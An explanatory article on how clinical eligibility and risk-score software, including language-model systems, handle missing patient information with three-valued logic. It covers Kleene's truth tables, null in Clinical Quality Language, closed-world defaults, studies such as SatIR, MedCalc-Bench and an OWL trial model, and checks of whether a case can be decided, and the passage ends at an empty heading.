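# True, false or unknown: AI eligibility decisions when patient information is incomplete

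## What a three-valued eligibility decision is

An eligibility decision applies a written rule to the facts about one patient to determine whether that patient qualifies for something, such as a place in a clinical trial, a drug, a risk category or payment by an insurer. The rule consists of criteria, each a single condition. Inclusion criteria must be true of the patient (for example, being an adult), and exclusion criteria must be false (for example, being pregnant). Ordinary software can apply such a rule to coded data, and researchers now also give the task to language models, which can read the free text of a doctor's notes.

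A patient's record rarely contains every fact that an eligibility rule requires. Doctors write down what mattered at the visit and order tests only when they have a reason to, and another clinic may hold part of the history. A program with only two outputs, yes and no, must still choose one when facts are missing. A three-valued decision adds a third output, unknown, for patients whose available facts do not determine whether they are eligible. Studies also call this output undeterminable, insufficient or unable to determine.

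### Four uses

Trial enrolment is the use that researchers have studied most closely. Before a trial team approaches a patient, someone checks the patient's record against each criterion. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave this first check to two models, which could label each criterion MET, NOT_MET, INSUFFICIENT or NOT_APPLICABLE. INSUFFICIENT is the unknown value. NOT_APPLICABLE means that the criterion does not concern the patient, such as an exclusion about reproduction when the patient is past that age, so it does not signal missing information. Few records will cover all of a trial's criteria, because the criteria can be long. *SatIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a system that matches patients to trials, translated trial criteria into formal logic and typically needed around 360 lines for a single trial.

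A rule for drug treatment has the same structure, with the disease that the drug treats among the inclusion criteria and the drug's dangers among the exclusions. But the patient is already under care, so the prescriber can often ask about a missing fact on the spot, and a patient wrongly judged eligible receives a drug that may harm them.

Risk scores produce a number or a category instead of a yes, and a missing test leaves that result undetermined. Software can easily hide this by printing a number anyway. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) describes a language model that estimated a hospital patient's risk of death from a record without some of the usual blood measurements. Steered by an instruction from the researchers, the model wrote that the missing measurements might reflect clinical stability, and it counted their absence as a protective factor.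 That may well be right, since doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well, but the model was still inferring the patient's condition from missing data.

In the United States, health insurance regulation includes the third answer. Many treatments need prior authorization, which means the insurer must agree before it will pay. CMS's *Prior Authorization API*, a page from the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists the three responses an insurer can give under the rule CMS-0057-F: approve the request and give the date or circumstance that ends the approval, deny it with a specific reason, or ask for the additional information it needs to decide. Insurers must return one of these through a standard software interface from 1 January 2027, according to CMS (2024). With the third response, the insurer both indicates that it cannot yet decide and tells the doctor's office what to send.

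### Fact, criterion and case

"Unknown" can describe a fact in the record, a criterion, or the whole case, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them. An invented patient helps to keep them apart. A drug has three criteria:

- the patient has type 2 diabetes;
- the patient's eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, is at least 30;
- the patient has never had pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas.

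The patient's record lists metformin, a common diabetes drug, and an eGFR of 55. It contains nothing about diabetes and nothing about pancreatitis.

As individual facts, the eGFR is documented and the two diagnoses are not. An undocumented diagnosis is different from an explicitly absent one, which would need a line such as "no history of pancreatitis". He and colleagues describe real notes of both kinds. One listed chest pain among the symptoms the patient had denied. Another was checked for visual symptoms before admission, but it contained only a current neurological examination and did not record whether the patient had had those symptoms. A fact can also be documented but not specific enough. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a record that lists only "appendicitis" when the trial requires acute appendicitis.

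A criterion is true or false if the available facts settle it, even when some information is missing. If a laboratory reports eGFR only as "above 60", the exact value is unknown, but the criterion "at least 30" is true. A criterion can also remain unknown when most of the facts are available. He and colleagues include a patient who had several symptoms of a complex syndrome, but whose record did not establish how long they had lasted. The criterion required a duration, so it remained unknown.

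People act on the decision about the whole case, and that decision can be known even when a criterion is unknown. For example, if the patient's eGFR were 25, the drug would be ruled out regardless of their diabetes or pancreatitis status.

### Missing information and model uncertainty

A language model's uncertainty about its answer is different from a fact missing from the record. Every competent reader of the record will find that the fact is missing. Low confidence depends on the model that did the reading, and another model or a nurse may find the same passage clear.

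He and colleagues draw the line in the definition of their labels: INSUFFICIENT describes the evidence, and no threshold on the model's confidence assigns it. One of their two models, JEV, makes the difference visible because it returns a probability for every permitted label. JEV does not write text. It chooses among fixed options, and its maker, TypeSafe, derives a confidence score from the probability of the likeliest one:

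c = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here K is the number of labels and p_max is the highest probability. The score is 0 when all labels are equally likely and 1 when the model gives one label a probability of 1. With three labels, a model that gives 90% to INSUFFICIENT has a confidence of 0.85, which in this case is high confidence that the fact is missing. A model that gives 40% to MET, 35% to NOT_MET and 25% to INSUFFICIENT has a confidence of 0.10, but you can't tell from this score whether the record is silent, contradictory or just hard to read.

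High confidence also does not prove that the necessary facts are in the note. On questions about hospital notes from the MIMIC-III collection, asked in batches, JEV (version 1.14.0) gave its chosen label a probability of at least 90% in 172 answers, and 20 of those disagreed with the reference label. Some errors concern facts that the note does contain. One patient had an abnormal platelet count early in the stay, and a later entry described the finding as resolved and probably erroneous. When asked whether the patient had a bleeding tendency or blood disorder, JEV answered MET, but the reference label was NOT_MET.

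Low confidence and missing information have different remedies. Rereading the record, using a better model or asking a human reviewer can resolve low confidence. But if nobody recorded whether the patient has had pancreatitis, none of these will help, and someone has to ask the patient, order a test or send for other records. If a system reports both problems as "unsure", its user can't tell which remedy is needed.

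### Kleene's truth tables

Deciding a case from the results of its criteria takes a logic with three values. The usual choice goes back to the American logician Stephen Kleene, who published it in 1938 and again in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* explains that Kleene was studying mathematical functions that have no output for some inputs, and needed a value for statements that such functions leave undefined. An eligibility criterion is in much the same position when the patient information needed to evaluate it is missing.

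The tables for Kleene's strong three-valued logic need only six rows to cover every combination, because the order of A and B makes no difference to "and" or "or".

| A | B | A and B | A or B | not A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| true | unknown | unknown | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown | true |
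| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The rules for "and", "or" and "not" are easier to remember with false written as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. The ½ places unknown between false and true, and is not a probability of 50%. Two independent events that each have a 50% probability both happen 25% of the time, but two unknowns joined by "and" give ½, which is still unknown.

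The two most important rows combine an unknown value with a known one and still give a definite result. "False and unknown" is false, and "true or unknown" is true, because the missing value could not change either result. For example, if a trial accepts patients with either a high blood-sugar reading or a current insulin prescription, a patient with the prescription meets the criterion even if the reading is missing.

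Eligibility rules mostly join their criteria with "and", after putting a "not" in front of each exclusion. The "not" deserves some care. In the labels of He and colleagues, MET on an exclusion criterion means that the disqualifying condition holds, so MET is bad news for the patient there and good news on an inclusion criterion. Once every criterion points the same way, the case takes the lowest value among them:

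- The patient is ineligible if at least one inclusion criterion is false or at least one exclusion criterion is true, even if others are unknown.
- The patient is eligible if every inclusion criterion is true and every exclusion criterion is false.
- Otherwise the case is unknown.

For the metformin patient, diabetes is ½, the eGFR of 55 makes the kidney criterion 1, and "no past pancreatitis" is 1 − ½, or ½. The smallest of the three values is ½, so the case is unknown. With an eGFR of 25, the kidney criterion would be 0 and the case would be false, because one failed criterion is enough to rule a patient out. A case is true only when every criterion is known to be met. Even if a diabetes diagnosis turned up tomorrow, the case of the patient with an eGFR of 55 would stay unknown until someone found out whether the patient had ever had pancreatitis.

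Other three-valued tables can give different answers. In the weak version of Kleene's logic, the third value stands for nonsense, and one nonsensical part makes the whole statement nonsensical. If that value were used for missing information, "false and unknown" would be unknown. The patient with an eGFR of 25 would then be undecided, and a clinic would look for a diagnosis that could not change the answer. Even the strong tables make "diabetes or no diabetes" unknown when diabetes is unknown, although the statement is true of everyone. Applying them step by step can therefore miss that a case is determinable, meaning that its answer is the same whatever the missing facts turn out to be.

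In *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering*, Erwin, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) use the strong tables for questions about government policies, including who can claim a benefit. A language model splits the policy into yes-or-no questions and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". A second model compares each question with the user's description of their situation. The value is True if the description implies a yes, False if it contradicts a yes, and Maybe if it does neither. Ordinary code then evaluates the formula, and if the result is Maybe, the system asks the user a follow-up question.

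### Null in Clinical Quality Language

Three-valued logic is familiar in medical computing. Clinical Quality Language (CQL), published by the health-data standards organisation HL7, is a formal language for decision-support rules and measures of the quality of care. HL7's *Author's Guide* to the language explains that CQL has a special value, null, for an unknown or missing value or result because clinical information is often incomplete. If a diagnosis has no onset date, a request for that date returns null, and a comparison such as "greater than" returns null when either side is null. The tables for "and", "or" and "not" in HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1* match Kleene's strong tables row for row, with null in the place of unknown.

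Dates illustrate the idea well because clinicians often know the year of an event but not the day. HL7 tests whether each of three such dates falls before 15 February 2014.

| CQL comparison | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Date(2012) < Date(2014, 2, 15) | true | Every day of 2012 is earlier |
| Date(2015) < Date(2014, 2, 15) | false | No day of 2015 is earlier |
| Date(2014) < Date(2014, 2, 15) | null | Some days of 2014 are earlier and some are not |

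The first two dates are incomplete but still give a definite answer. HL7's *Language Semantics* extends this to lengths of time by treating an imprecise value as a range. The time from 15 January 2014 to an unspecified day in February 2014 is at least 17 and at most 44 days, so "more than 2 days" is true, "more than 50 days" is false, and "more than 20 days" is null. HL7 calls such a range an uncertainty, which its *Glossary* defines as a value that is present but not precisely known. The word here describes the data, not a model's confidence.

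CQL treats missing values more strictly in arithmetic than in logic. Two plus null is null, so a risk score calculated as a plain sum of points is null if any item is missing, even if the remaining items already put the patient in the top category.

A rule in CQL can also lose the third value without its author noticing. A search for diagnoses always returns a list, which is empty when the record holds no diabetes entry. The natural test for diabetes is whether the list contains anything, and for an empty list this gives false, not null. Written this way, the metformin patient's rule would fail on diabetes, pass on pancreatitis and report the patient as ineligible. A missing eGFR would instead give unknown, because the latest value of an empty list is null and so is its comparison with 30. A "where" clause can also lose the third value, because it keeps only the items whose condition is true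 and drops those whose condition is null or false. An author who wants unknown for an undocumented disease has to write a rule that returns true for a recorded diagnosis, false for a recorded denial and null when the record has neither.

### Three ways of treating the gaps

Kleene's tables and CQL determine what follows from an unknown value. They don't specify when missing patient information should count as unknown, and designers of eligibility software disagree about this.

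The closed-world default treats anything undocumented as false or normal, so the metformin patient is treated as having no diabetes and is ineligible. The open-world reading treats anything undocumented as unknown, so the patient's eligibility is unknown until someone either finds a fact that rules the drug out or confirms both missing criteria. Inference uses other entries in the record to fill gaps, so the metformin counts as evidence of unrecorded diabetes, an implied comorbidity, and only the pancreatitis question remains.

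Working systems mix the three treatments of missing information. Zhou and colleagues assume that a patient's record contains every fact important enough for a doctor to have written down. When the record doesn't mention a trial condition, their system, SatIR, uses a language model to judge whether it is that important, and then sets the condition to false, sets it to true or leaves it unconstrained. SatIR also infers likely diagnoses from symptoms, mainly because the patient notes in its test data often omit the diagnosis. In a dataset from an earlier trial-matching system, TrialGPT, He and colleagues worked with a similar compromise. They instructed the models not to treat every omitted fact as absent, or every omission as insufficient information. If a record left out an important condition that a doctor would normally record, that could count as evidence that the patient didn't have it.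 Under that policy, an unmentioned major disease can yield NOT_MET while an unmentioned minor detail yields INSUFFICIENT, and the correct label depends on a judgement about what doctors usually write down.

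## The case for reading silence as no

The closed-world default fits the way doctors write. A note about a sore knee covers the knee, its treatment and whatever else in the patient's history affects them. It doesn't list the thousands of diseases the patient has never had. Doctors already apply the default much of the time when they read such notes. If they find nothing about pancreatitis in a patient's history, they usually proceed as if the patient never had it, because a colleague who knew of an episode would probably have written it down.

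Software that counts every undocumented fact as unknown would confirm very few patients as eligible, because the record would have to show that they meet every criterion. Ateya, Delaney and Speedie (2016), in *The value of structured data elements from electronic health records*, split the eligibility rules of 228 British primary care studies into 2,619 simple statements, about 11 per study. Two of them judged whether the coded fields of a typical electronic record could settle each statement. They judged that the fields could settle 74% of the statements, but could settle every statement for only 14% of the studies.

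A field can also exist but be empty. In a study of 15 trials in German hospitals, cited by Ateya and colleagues, Köpcke and colleagues found only 64% of the relevant clinical data in actual patients' records. If each of ten criteria had a 64% chance of being documented, independently of the others, about 1% of patients would have records covering all ten. Even at 95% per criterion, only 60% would. Software without a default could not confirm the remaining patients as eligible.

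The 74% figure seems to depend on reading silence as no. Ateya and colleagues list a previous total knee replacement among the statements that are easy to settle from a record. A patient who has had the operation has an entry for it, but a patient who hasn't will usually have no entry, so the "no" comes from silence. Many criteria are easy for software only because the designer has already decided what an empty field means.

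### Negation as failure

Databases have long treated missing facts as false. If a railway timetable lists no train at 3 a.m., travellers conclude that there isn't one, although no line rules it out. The closed-world assumption is that the database contains every true fact of the kind in question. Programs apply it through negation as failure, which means treating a statement as false if they try to derive it from the stored facts and can't.

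Conclusions reached by reading silence as no are provisional. One new line about an old episode of pancreatitis can make an eligible patient ineligible, even though every earlier entry was correct. Under Kleene's tables, a new fact can turn an unknown into true or false, but it can't overturn a result already settled by correct facts. A designer who chooses the closed-world default gives up this stability to get an answer in every case.

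In CQL, a language for clinical rules, rule writers can apply the default to one criterion at a time. The test "is not true" always returns true or false, even when the value is null, whereas a plain "not" returns null.

| Past pancreatitis | not pancreatitis | pancreatitis is not true |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| null | null | true |

HL7, which publishes CQL, voted twelve to none to accept a request for guidance on this pattern. The request's example is doNotPerform, a field that marks an order as an instruction not to do something. The test "doNotPerform is not true" accepts an order if the field is false or missing. Treating a missing value as false is reasonable here because anyone who wants to forbid a treatment has a strong reason to fill in the field. The request also mentions fields that permit "unknown" as a code. A field coded "unknown" is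 not null, so a rule that checks only for null will treat it as answered.

Another advantage of writing "is not true" is that other people can see the default in the rule and argue with it. When a search returns an empty list, an undocumented disease also counts as false, but the rule's author may never have chosen that default.

### The chance that the patient has the disease anyway

How safe the default is for a particular condition depends on three rates:

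- p, the prevalence, is the share of patients who have the condition;
- r is the share of patients with the condition whose records mention it;
- a is the share of patients without the condition whose records state that it is absent.

Suppose that records contain gaps but no false entries. The patients who have the condition and a silent record then make up p(1 − r) of the total, and those who don't have it and have a silent record make up (1 − p)(1 − a). The chance that a patient with a silent record has the condition is the first group's share of both:

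P(present | silence) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 20% have a condition, and doctors record its absence in 30% of those who don't. Of the 800 patients without the condition, 560 have records that don't mention it. The accuracy of reading silence as no depends on how often doctors record the condition in the 200 who have it.

| Condition recorded when present | Silent records, condition present | Silent records, condition absent | Chance of the condition given silence |
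|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 560 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 100 | 560 | 15.2% |

When recording is good, silence lowers the chance from 20% to about 3%, so reading it as "no" is right about 97 times in 100. When recording is poor, the chance falls only to about 15%, so silence is weak evidence for "no".

Silence is informative when r and a differ. If doctors recorded both presence and absence 90% of the time, 20 patients with the condition and 80 without it would have silent records, so the chance that a patient with a silent record had the condition would still be 20%. If they recorded absence 80% of the time but presence only 50%, silence would raise the chance to 38%. Counterintuitively, recording absence more often makes the default less reliable, because it leaves fewer silent records but a larger share of them belong to patients with the condition. The default suits conditions that doctors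 almost always write down when they find them and rarely mention otherwise.

Reading silence as no is also safer when a condition is rare. If a condition affects 1% of patients, and doctors record its presence half the time and its absence again 30% of the time, a patient whose record doesn't mention it has about a 0.7% chance of having it. But small risks add up over a long list of exclusions. If ten conditions go unmentioned and each independently has a 0.7% chance of being present, there is a 7% chance that the patient has at least one. At 3.4% each, that chance is 30%.

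The recording rates in these examples are illustrative. Measuring r for diabetes would mean identifying patients with diabetes from another source, such as blood tests, and counting how many of their records mention it. A general completeness figure can't replace that measurement. Köpcke's 64% averages over many kinds of data and does not separate present conditions from absent ones, so it doesn't show how useful silence is as evidence. If doctors recorded a condition in 64% of patients who have it and recorded its absence in 30% of those who don't, silence would lower the chance that a patient has it from a prevalence of 20% to 11%. If they recorded both presence and absence 64% of the time, the chance would stay at 20% and silence would provide no evidence.

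### Salience in SatIR

Nobody is likely to measure r for every condition in the half a million trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. Stanford's SatIR instead uses its language model to judge whether a fact is important enough for a doctor to record, a quality that SatIR's *Handling Missingness with Salience* calls salience.

The model makes a similar judgement when a record is vaguer than the trial's criterion. A patient whose record lists only "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis, but not one for ruptured suppurative appendicitis, because a doctor would have written down something that serious. SatIR writes this tolerance into the trial's formula as "acute appendicitis or appendicitis" and stores each judgement so that an expert can review or override it. If a language model decides the whole match in one step, its assumptions about missing facts are much harder to inspect.

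Salience is roughly an estimate of r, but the formula also includes the prevalence and the rate at which doctors record absence. A model that judges only importance leaves both out. If an important condition is very common among the patients in question, there is still a substantial chance that a patient has it when the record is silent.

Zhou and colleagues tested SatIR on 59 synthetic patients and 3,621 trials. They used GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 to repair faulty translations of the trial rules. In searches for a treatment for the patient's main complaint, SatIR found an average of 3.25 suitable trials per patient, compared with 2.17 for the earlier system TrialGPT when both returned the same number of results. GPT-5 decided which trials were suitable. Two clinicians checked 27 of its decisions, and one accepted 25 and the other 24.

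One of those decisions concerned a trial that required former smokers. The patient was a heavy smoker who probably had chronic lung disease, and his record didn't show whether he had quit. GPT-5 counted the criterion as unmet and ruled him ineligible. One clinician accepted this, but the other rejected it on the grounds that the model had assumed he was still smoking.

Results against human labels are mixed. On a second collection, with 50 synthetic patients, SatIR found between 45% and 54% of the trials that human assessors had labelled relevant and eligible, depending on the aim of the search, while TrialGPT found between 14% and 27%. On the original labels of the first collection, SatIR did worse than several rivals. In searches for the main complaint, it found 42% of the labelled matches and the best rival found 50%. Zhou and colleagues give this result less weight because the assessors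 had labelled only some of the pairs and had not judged them against the same aims. All these tests compare whole systems that differ in many ways, so they can't show how much of SatIR's advantage comes from its treatment of silence.

SatIR's failures are more informative on that point. Zhou and colleagues examined suitable trials that TrialGPT had found and SatIR had missed. Of 57 clear failures, they traced 6 to the judgement about missing facts and 8 to the judgement about vague ones, together about a quarter. Doctors can record an important fact accurately without using the trial's words for it. One trial required a diagnosis of "widespread metastatic malignant neoplastic disease". Cancer that has spread through the body is an important fact, but doctors are unlikely to record it in that form, so the absence of that diagnosis from the record meant little. In another case, the record listed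 a depressive disorder and the trial treated major depressive disorder. SatIR did not accept the broader term, so the patient lost the match.

In each of these cases, a patient lost the opportunity to join a trial. The count does not include patients who passed an exclusion criterion because nobody had documented a dangerous condition.

### MedCalc-Bench's convention

Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,047 questions for *MedCalc-Bench*, a well-known test of medical calculation. Each question asks a model to work out a score or measurement from a patient note, using one of 55 medical calculators. If the note doesn't mention a yes-or-no input, such as a history of liver disease, the code that produces the reference answer assumes that it is false. Numerical inputs, such as a blood pressure, had to be in the note, and the team discarded real notes that lacked one.

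They say only that a note may not report every such variable. One of the calculators, for example, takes 31 inputs, and few notes would cover them all. Khandekar and colleagues required real notes to contain at least half of the inputs, so the default never had to fill in most of them.

One of their sample notes shows the convention at its most reasonable. A 70-year-old man has pneumonia and is scored with CURB-65, a severity score that gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of at least 65. He gets one point each for his urea, blood pressure and age, and none for his breathing. When GPT-4 extracted the inputs, it listed confusion as not mentioned. Strictly, his score is 3 or 4. Under the convention, confusion counts as absent and his score is 3. This is probably right, since the staff who treated him were able to question him about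 his cats and would have had good reason to note confusion.

The assumption is harder to justify when more points depend on it. For the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates risk in patients with bleeding in the gut, the code applies the default to four inputs worth up to 7 points in total. Each of these conditions adds points, so treating conditions the note doesn't mention as absent gives the lowest score the note allows and may put the patient in too low a risk category (under-triage).

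Negation as failure also treats a fact that nobody recorded the same as one that the software failed to find. In an example from Khandekar and colleagues, GPT-4 applied a rule for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. It found no mention of earlier clots, although the note described a scan showing both new and long-standing clots in both lungs. Such mistakes lower r in the formula. If software overlooked a tenth of all relevant entries, the 3% chance in the well-recorded example would rise to about 6%.

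Programming errors can have the same effect. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. One was a misspelt field name that removed the liver disease points from every patient who had the disease. The program gave no warning, because it is normal for a patient to have no liver points. If the missing field had produced an unknown, every patient's score would have been unknown, and somebody would have looked for the cause.

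Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, recomputed the benchmark's answers without requiring a number for every question. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each question and told it to answer "unknown" if a necessary fact was missing and could not reasonably be inferred. The runs agreed closely enough to give an answer for 887 of the 1,047 questions, and 66 of these answers, about 7%, were "unknown". This percentage is not an error rate for the closed-world default, because some questions did not suit the patient, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient with low blood sugar, and because Gemini may itself have treated some silences as "no" when it gave a number.

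Ye and colleagues conclude that forcing a model to give a number is unsafe when required inputs are missing, and that a benchmark should give credit for abstaining, which the original scoring does not. GPT-4's best score in 2024 was 50.9%, and Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that GPT-5.2-Thinking could reach 95% to 97% if given the formulas. But a model can score that well by following the benchmark's convention, so such a score isn't evidence that the model would detect a missing input.

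### The default and the metformin patient

Under the default, the metformin patient counts as having neither diabetes, an inclusion criterion, nor pancreatitis, an exclusion criterion, and so is denied the drug. If someone then adds the diabetes diagnosis, the answer changes to "eligible", although nobody has asked about pancreatitis.

Reading silence as no can be cautious or lenient, depending on whether the missing fact belongs to an inclusion or an exclusion criterion. A patient may be denied a useful drug if an inclusion criterion is wrongly read as unmet, or given a drug that may harm them if an exclusion criterion is wrongly read as absent.

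A defender of the default can reply that the two mistakes are not equally likely. Suppose that 1% of such patients have had pancreatitis and that doctors record it half the time. If a patient's record doesn't mention pancreatitis, the chance that the patient has had it is about 0.5%. A prescriber might accept that chance when the risk is mild, but perhaps not when the risk is serious and the patient is in the room and can answer the question.

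The same defence fails for diabetes, because the relevant prevalence is that among patients who take metformin. If 90% of them had diabetes, and doctors recorded the disease in 90% of those who had it and its absence in 30% of those who didn't, a patient on metformin whose record didn't mention diabetes would still have a 56% chance of having it, so reading silence as "no" would be wrong more often than right.

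A CQL author could respond by writing "pancreatitis is not true" and leaving an undocumented diabetes diagnosis as null. The patient's case would then be unknown only because of diabetes. That rule is defensible, but someone has to choose the default for each criterion, knowing roughly how common the condition is among the patients concerned, how reliably doctors record it and how serious a mistake would be. Salience alone would not separate the two diseases, because a doctor would normally record either.

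## The case for returning unknown

Even with a well-chosen default for every criterion, a program that outputs only yes or no doesn't show the doctor which facts it assumed. For example, software that treats missing information as a no reports both the metformin patient and a patient whose eGFR is below 30 as ineligible. No further information can change the result for the patient with the low eGFR, but a couple of questions might reverse it for the metformin patient, and the output gives nobody a reason to ask them.

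The safety argument for a third output rests on the difference between a patient proven ineligible and one not proven eligible. A program with only two outputs must answer yes or no even when neither is proven, and that answer looks the same as a proven one. Returning "unknown" distinguishes unproven cases from proven ones. If the software also lists the criteria it could not settle, the doctor knows what to ask, such as whether the patient has diabetes or has ever had pancreatitis.

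### Nine patients in a fictitious trial

Dameron, Besana and colleagues (2013) worked out this argument for cancer trials in *OWL model of clinical trial eligibility criteria compatible with partially-known information*. They invented a trial with two inclusion criteria, prostate cancer and no metastasis (spread to other parts of the body), and two exclusion criteria, age over 70 and diabetes. All nine of their patients have prostate cancer, and none is over 70. The patients differ only in whether metastasis and diabetes are present, absent or unknown, and together they cover all nine combinations.

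| | No diabetes | Diabetes unknown | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metastasis | include | propose | exclude |
| Metastasis unknown | propose | propose | exclude |
| Metastasis | exclude | exclude | exclude |

"Propose" means the trial team should consider the patient, assuming the missing facts turn out to meet the trial's criteria. A program that accepts only patients it can prove eligible would accept one of the nine and reject the other eight. Five of those rejections are correct, including two for patients with an unknown fact, because known metastasis or diabetes is enough to rule a patient out. The other three are wrong because the program treats a failure to prove eligibility as proof of ineligibility.

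This program is stricter than the closed-world default in MedCalc-Bench because it requires proof that the patient does not have diabetes. A program that treated undocumented diabetes as absent would accept the patient with no metastasis and unknown diabetes status.

If a program treats whatever it cannot prove as false, its decision can depend on how a criterion is worded. Dameron and colleagues give the example of ischaemic heart disease, which results from a poor blood supply to the heart. If "absence of ischaemic heart disease" is an inclusion criterion, hardly any patient will meet it, because records usually mention the disease only when it is present. If the same requirement is written as an exclusion criterion, "presence of ischaemic heart disease", a patient whose record doesn't mention the disease passes. Rewriting the inclusion criterion as an exclusion criterion solves the problem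 here. But when the absence of a disease is an exclusion criterion, the rewritten rule requires the disease to be present, and the program rejects every patient whose record doesn't mention it.

Another option is to assume whatever favours the patient, by counting each undecided inclusion criterion as met and each undecided exclusion criterion as not met. This would prevent the rejection of the three patients who were wrongly rejected. But the assumed value would depend on which list the criterion is in, not on how likely it is to be true. The program would also have to keep track of its assumptions and work out which ones mattered. For example, not knowing whether a patient has diabetes matters only if the patient does not have metastasis.

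Dameron and colleagues instead used OWL, the Web Ontology Language, in which a missing statement counts as neither true nor false. For each criterion, they created one class for patients known to meet it and another for patients known not to. A patient whose record doesn't mention diabetes belongs to neither diabetes class. The software places patients in the trial's "include" class if they are known to meet every inclusion criterion and known not to meet any exclusion criterion. It places them in the "exclude" class if at least one criterion is known to rule them out, and it records whether that was an inclusion or an exclusion criterion. Everyone else remains a possible candidate, and the facts to obtain are those for the criteria on which the patient belongs to neither class. The software reproduced the table above for the nine patients.

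### Prostate cancer cases at Rennes

Real records had far more gaps than the invented ones. Dameron and colleagues examined 286 prostate cancer cases that specialists at Rennes university hospital in France had discussed at weekly meetings between October 2008 and March 2009. The cases covered 252 patients, some of whom were discussed more than once. Before each meeting, staff filled in a form with 65 fields. The form distinguished "no" from missing information. For an earlier tumour, for example, the choices were "yes", "no" and "not specified".

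Staff left 11,323 values unspecified. The paper's text gives this as 60.90% of all values, but its abstract says 58.64%. The figure in the text fits the total of 18,590 values (286 forms with 65 fields each). On average, a case lacked 39.6 of the 65 values, and even the most complete case lacked 22.

The specialists were considering patients for four prostate cancer trials. For each trial, every patient lacked at least one of the values needed, so a program that required proof of every criterion would have rejected every patient for all four. The specialists found 30, 23, 6 and 2 eligible patients for the four trials, which adds up to 61, although the total in the paper's conclusion is 62.

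Dameron and colleagues then ran their OWL system on two of the trials, which they label CT1 and CT3.

| Result for the 286 cases | CT1 | CT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 149 | 34 |
| Ineligible | 137 | 252 |
| Found eligible by the specialists | 30 | 6 |
| Of those, unknown in the OWL system | 30 | 6 |

The system confirmed no patients as eligible, which supports the objection that an open-world reading rarely produces a yes. It was useful because it ruled out 137 cases for CT1 and 252 for CT3, which the specialists could have skipped without losing anyone they considered eligible. They would still have had to review about five unknown cases for each eligible patient in CT1, and nearly six in CT3.

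Many of those reviews had little to do with missing values. Of the 28 CT3 candidates the specialists turned down, 15 had no evidence of recurring cancer, a requirement that the system's criteria evidently did not capture. Another 6 were turned down because of information that was not available at the first check, 5 because of facts that were in the patient's report but missing from the database, and 2 because too much information was missing.

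Stricter criteria shortened the list of candidates but excluded some eligible patients. In CT1, the specialists had passed over several patients who met the written criteria because their Gleason score, a grade of how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope, was too low. When Dameron and colleagues added a minimum score of 7, the number of possible candidates fell from 149 to 67, but this excluded 6 of the 30 eligible patients, all of whom had a score of 6. A similar change to CT3 halved the list to 17 and excluded 3 of the 6 eligible patients.

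This is good evidence that a system can safely reject many patients from very incomplete records, but weaker evidence against well-chosen defaults. Dameron and colleagues compared their system with one that requires proof of everything, and did not report how many of the 36 eligible patients a more lenient default would have found. The specialists also decided from incomplete information, so they must have filled some gaps themselves, either with assumptions or with facts that were not on the form.

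### Determinable cases

Software should return unknown when the missing facts could change the answer. If they couldn't, the case is determinable and the software should return yes or no. The number of missing facts is a poor basis for this decision. Every Rennes case lacked at least 22 values, yet the system could still rule out 252 of them for CT3.

Determinability is easy to check for a score with a threshold. The software computes the lowest and the highest total that the missing facts allow. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, a test of language models, define the possible results as follows, with T for the threshold:

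- If S_min ≥ T, the patient reaches the threshold whatever the missing facts are.
- If S_max < T, the patient cannot reach it.
- If S_min < T ≤ S_max, the answer depends on the missing facts and is unknown.

One of their scoring systems, CHADS2, estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode). A total of 2 or more means high risk. The three patients below are invented.

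| Patient | Missing from the record | Lowest score | Highest score | High risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, earlier stroke | Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes | 2 | 5 | yes |
| Aged 60, no heart failure, diabetes or earlier stroke | High blood pressure | 0 | 1 | no |
| Aged 78, no heart failure, diabetes or earlier stroke | High blood pressure | 1 | 2 | unknown |

The patient with the earlier stroke has the most missing facts but is certainly at high risk. The other two patients are both missing blood pressure information, but it only matters for the 78-year-old, so somebody needs to check that patient's blood pressure.

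Treating missing information as "no" gives the lowest possible score. This does no harm to the two 60-year-olds, because their risk category is the same at both ends of the range. But it would place the 78-year-old in the lower-risk category even though their blood pressure is unknown. The pneumonia patient from MedCalc-Bench had a CURB-65 score of either 3 or 4. Severe pneumonia starts at a score of 3, so this patient's pneumonia can also be classified as severe without the missing information.

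Using a plain sum in CQL is the opposite mistake, because it returns null for all three CHADS2 patients. A rule's author can avoid both mistakes by calculating the sum twice, once with 0 points for each missing item and once with full points.

The lowest and highest sums are enough only if the missing items can occur in any combination. CHA2DS2-VASc, a later version of the stroke score, gives 2 points for an age of at least 75 and 1 point for an age of 65 to 74. Nobody can be in both age groups, but if the patient's age is missing, a program that adds both items will allow 3 points for age. This makes the highest score 1 point too high, and the program might return unknown for a patient whose risk category is certain.

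### Checking every completion

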